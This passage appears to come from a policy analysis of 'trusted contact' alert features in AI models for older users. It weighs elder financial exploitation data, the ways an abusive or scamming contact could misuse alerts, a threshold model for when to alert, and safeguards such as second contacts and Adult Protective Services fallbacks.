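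The two agencies also seem to disagree about amounts. The CFPB found larger losses when the victim knew the suspect, whereas FinCEN's average was higher for scams ($129,483) than for thefts ($98,863). This may be because FinCEN's figures include attempted payments. If a bank blocks a $200,000 transfer to a scammer, FinCEN counts it, but the CFPB's loss figures don't include it. The CFPB's averages are therefore a better guide to what victims lose, though they are older.

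Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show even less of what happens inside families, because people usually go to the FTC about dishonest businesses and scammers. Almazora (2026) writes in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* that people aged 60 and over reported roughly $3 billion in losses to the FTC in 2025, five times the 2020 figure.

Relatives made up 58.5% of the 41,531 perpetrators in Adult Protective Services cases from 31 states in fiscal 2023, according to the Administration for Community Living. Victims' children accounted for 23.4% of all perpetrators and spouses for 10.0%. These figures include neglect and physical abuse as well as theft, so they overstate how much a company should suspect relatives of stealing. For exploitation alone, people unrelated to the victim were the largest group, but that group includes neighbors and paid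 aides as well as strangers.

All of these sources describe people already under suspicion, but a company needs to know how many relatives would misuse an alert. CFPB cites a national survey by Acierno and colleagues in which 5.2% of older people had been financially exploited by a relative or caregiver. Even if all of them had named their exploiter as a trusted contact, about 95% of contacts would not have exploited the person who named them. Survey estimates of financial exploitation range from 3.5% to 15%, partly because the surveys define it differently.

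### How a contact can do harm

An abuser can do harm before the assistant sends any alert, by pressuring the user to name them as a trusted contact. A son might tell his mother that he will stop driving her to the doctor unless she adds him. *Perpetrator Identity and Poly-victimization*, from the National Center on Elder Abuse, reports that between 53% and 64% of elder abuse victims lived with the perpetrator. About a third of perpetrators depended on the victim for money. Someone who lives with the user and needs her money has both the opportunity and a reason to influence her choice.

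The contact may also be a scammer. A man whom a user met online could suggest that she name him as her contact, saying he worries about her living alone. ChatGPT's feature requires the contact to accept an invitation, but that wouldn't stop him. If the assistant later noticed that she was about to send him $10,000, he would learn from the alert that the company was suspicious. He could then give her a better story or move her to another app.

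A relative who wants control could collect alerts as evidence. Suppose a son has received three alerts in a year that someone may be pressuring his mother to send money. He could show them to a court when he applies to become her guardian, or to his sisters when he asks them to let him handle the house sale. The alerts don't show that she lacks capacity, but a worried family may think they do. The company should state in every alert that it hasn't assessed the user's mental abilities and may be wrong that someone is pressuring her.

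The most dangerous alert tells a contact that the user has complained about them. A user might write that money is missing and that her son, who is her trusted contact, has her card. If the company then tells him that she may be a victim of financial exploitation, he learns that she has noticed. He could take away her phone, hide the bank statements or hurt her. Even an alert with no details could reveal her suspicion if he is the only other person with access to her account.

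Other contacts ignore the message. They may think it is spam, assume someone else is dealing with it, or have stopped speaking to her. If the company believes the contact is helping, it may wait when it should try someone else. It could ask contacts to confirm with one tap that they have reached her, and message a second contact if they don't.

A willing contact may also have a failing memory. Five of the ten helpers interviewed by Lee and colleagues said they had at times experienced cognitive decline beyond normal ageing. They were aged 62 to 83, and one 83-year-old was helping a friend of 67. Nobody tested them, and a sample of ten can't show how common this is. But older people often name a spouse or a friend of about the same age, who may forget the alert or believe the same scammer. Asking both the user and the contact each year whether the arrangement still suits them would catch some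 of these cases.

### A warning from research on children

Child-safety researchers Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, for which they interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. Discussing OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the researchers warn that a guardian monitoring a user could invade the user's privacy or even be the person causing the harm.

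This is the researchers' own comment. They interviewed the practitioners in July and August 2025, months before the feature launched. But some practitioners made a similar point about chatbots that tell children to talk to their parents. One said that a child who is going hungry because a parent has an addiction could be worse off after raising it with that parent. Another warned that in some communities, telling parents about a pregnancy could be life-threatening.

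The warning applies less directly to adults, who can choose a neighbor as their contact and replace her later, whereas children can't choose their parents. ChatGPT's contacts also don't monitor anyone. The warning applies more directly to alerts sent to the parents of teenagers.

But an older woman may have little choice of contact if she depends on her son for meals, transport and a place to live. Her choice can also turn out badly years later if he starts gambling or loses his job. The warning therefore applies most strongly to the users who need the most help and are least able to change their contact.

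The practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about a young person's situation before giving advice, and the same would help older users. Before an assistant suggests that a woman call her son about missing money, it should ask who has access to the account and whom she would feel safe talking to. It should also avoid calling the son an abuser. One practitioner said young people often back away when someone describes their situation as abuse or neglect, even if the description is accurate. An older mother may react the same way, particularly if she wants the money back but doesn't want her son arrested.

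### How misuse changes the threshold

The rule for when to alert assumed that the contact would try to help. In the main example, B (the harm prevented) was 10 and C (the harm of a false alarm) was 5, so the threshold was 33%.

Now let q be the chance that the contact misuses the alert, and let H be the harm they then do. The alert brings its usual benefit only if the contact doesn't misuse it, so B becomes:

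(1 − q) × 10 − q × H.

If H is 10 and q is 0.1, B is 9 − 1, or 8, and the threshold rises to 5/13, or 38%. If q is 0.3, B is 7 − 3, or 4, and the threshold is 56%. If q is 0.5, B is zero, and the company shouldn't send the alert no matter how sure it is that there is a scam.

These figures are slightly too low, because an abusive contact can also misuse a false alarm. A son who wants to become his mother's guardian may not care whether the scam was real. If he does the same harm either way, C rises from 5 to 5 + q × H. The last column of the table includes this increase.

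| Chance of misuse (q) | Harm prevented (B) | Alert if the chance is above | The same, if the contact also misuses false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 38% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | never | never |

A small risk of misuse matters more when the potential harm is greater. If the woman could lose her home through misuse, H might be 40. A 10% chance of misuse would then raise the threshold to 50%, even without counting false alarms, and a 20% chance would rule out alerts.

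A contact who ignores alerts affects the rule differently, by lowering B. The original B already assumed a 50% chance that the alert would fail. If the contact is so forgetful that the alert would prevent only a quarter of losses, B falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 50%. That is a reason to find a second contact, whereas the danger posed by an abusive contact is a reason not to send the alert.

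The company can't measure q for a particular son, but it can tell which kinds of alert are riskier. In the "safe account" case, the thief is a stranger on the phone, so the daughter is unlikely to be involved. Alerts about unexplained withdrawals are riskier. Suppose someone the user knows is responsible for two-thirds of these withdrawals, as with the suspects in the CFPB's bank reports, and in half of those cases this person is also her trusted contact. Then q is about one in three, and the threshold is 60% before counting misused false alarms. The evidence of theft is also likely to be weaker, since she may have forgotten withdrawing the money herself. A company could reasonably alert contacts about recognized scams by strangers and never about missing money.

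### Testing the safeguards

#### Private setup

The assistant could ask the user whether she is alone before she names a contact, and ask her to confirm the choice a few days later at a different time of day. These checks might stop a caller who is rushing her through the settings, but they would do little against a son who lives with her, because he can be in the room both times or tap the buttons himself.

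When a user's trusted contact is a son who abuses her, being able to turn off alerts to him helps her more if she can do it secretly. If the company sends no notice, he can't tell from his own phone that alerts are off, but he could still check hers. The setting should therefore look much the same whether alerts are on or off, and she should be able to change it from another device.

#### Verified identity

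NASAA wants brokerages to confirm that they are talking to the right person, which would prevent a thief from posing as Anna. But this check wouldn't stop an abusive son, since he is who he claims to be. A romance scammer may also pass a basic check, because he controls the email address and phone number that the user entered.

Asking for an identity document would make things harder for the scammer, but it would also put off honest contacts and leave the company holding more data about them. Asking the user whether she has met her contact in person would have fewer drawbacks. If she says she hasn't, the assistant can explain why that is risky and ask her to choose someone else.

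#### Two contacts

A second contact is the best protection if the first doesn't respond. ChatGPT allows only one contact, whereas US regulators have told banks they can let customers name "one or more" trusted persons, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation*.

Two contacts can also monitor each other. In a typical case that the CFPB compiled from many reports, a son with power of attorney spends his mother's money at casinos and liquor stores, and the bank investigates because her daughter calls. If a user has given one child power of attorney, it makes sense to name someone else as her trusted contact.

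But alerting both contacts at once makes it more likely that the alert reaches a dangerous person. If each has a 10% chance of misusing an alert, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will is 19%. The chance that both will is only 1%, so an honest contact can usually object. For most alerts, it is safer to alert one contact first, and turn to the other if the first doesn't answer or the user has accused them. The two should preferably live apart, because a son and his wife, for example, may use the same phone and have the same motive for abuse.

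#### Skipping a contact the user has accused

FINRA lets brokerages leave a suspected contact out of an alert, and an AI company should do the same whenever the user has said that the contact takes her money, threatens her or frightens her. Some of these accusations will be false, but the company doesn't have to find out which, because if even half are true, q is at least 0.5 and the alert isn't worth sending in the main example.

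A scammer could exploit this by persuading the woman to tell her assistant that Anna steals from her. The company would then skip an honest daughter when she was needed. With a second contact, the scammer would have to discredit two people. The assistant can also ask the woman later, when no payment is pending, whether she still wants it to contact Anna. In the meantime, the company shouldn't tell Anna that it skipped her or why.

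#### No alerts about the contact's own conduct

The company could also promise never to alert a contact about something the contact may have done, even if the user hasn't complained. For example, if a user's trusted contact is her son and she asks how to add him to her bank account, the company shouldn't send him a message about possible exploitation.

To follow this rule, the software has to identify the person she means. She may write "my boy" or "Mike" when the contact's name is Michael, or say only that "he" needs the money. The company could ask at setup how she is related to the contact and what she calls them. If the software still can't identify who is involved, it should talk only to her.

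This safeguard is the most useful one against an abusive contact because it doesn't require the company to judge anyone's character. But it also means that a trusted contact feature will rarely catch theft by relatives. Companies that offer the feature should tell users this, or families may assume that it protects against everyone, including relatives.

#### An agency or professional as a fallback

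Adult Protective Services is usually too slow to stop a transfer to a scammer, but theft by a relative often goes on for months, so an investigation can still stop some of it. An investigator can also visit the home and talk to the woman alone, which an assistant can't do.

The assistant should first explain what the agency does and offer her its number. She may be reluctant to call if she fears losing her son's help or ending up in a nursing home. The company should report a case itself only if she agreed to that at setup.

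When a brokerage can't reach the customer or the contacts, NASAA suggests that it take its concerns to a supervisor or the authorities and record every attempt. An AI company could keep similar records so it can check later whether its fallback worked.

A user could also name a professional, such as a lawyer or a social worker. A professional may be easier to reach during office hours and has less of a stake in an inheritance, but will probably charge. Professionals can also be dishonest, and paid caregivers were the second most common suspects in the thefts in FinCEN's data. The safest choice is someone with no access to the user's accounts or home.

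### People with nobody to name

Some users have no relative or friend they could name, and others have only the person who is exploiting them. There is no reliable count of either group. ExpertClick's *Elder Abuse Reporting*, an article on a press-release site, cites the Census Bureau for a figure of 22.1 million "solo agers" in the United States in 2022. It describes solo agers as unmarried people who live alone and have no children to rely on.

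That number is about a third of all Americans over 65, far too many for such a narrow group. It probably includes everyone above a certain age who lives alone, many of whom have children. Even a true solo ager may have a good friend. In half of the pairs Lee and colleagues studied, the helper was a friend or neighbor. But a married woman whose husband controls her money may have nobody safe to name, and a count of people living alone would not include her.

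These users can still get most of an assistant's help, because its questions, warnings and payment delays don't require a contact. Users could also let the company report a suspected theft to Adult Protective Services.

A charity could act as the contact for people who have no one else. Cha and colleagues suggest that chatbots connect young people to vetted services such as hotlines and nonprofits, and an organization for older people could offer a similar service. Its staff could call the woman within the hour and stay on the line while she rang her bank. Someone would have to pay for the service, and the charity would need to vet its staff, because they would learn which older people live alone and are easy to deceive.

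The company should let users decline to name a trusted contact without losing any other protection. If it reminds a lonely user every week that her setup is incomplete, she may name whoever is nearest, perhaps a new friend who has started asking about her savings.
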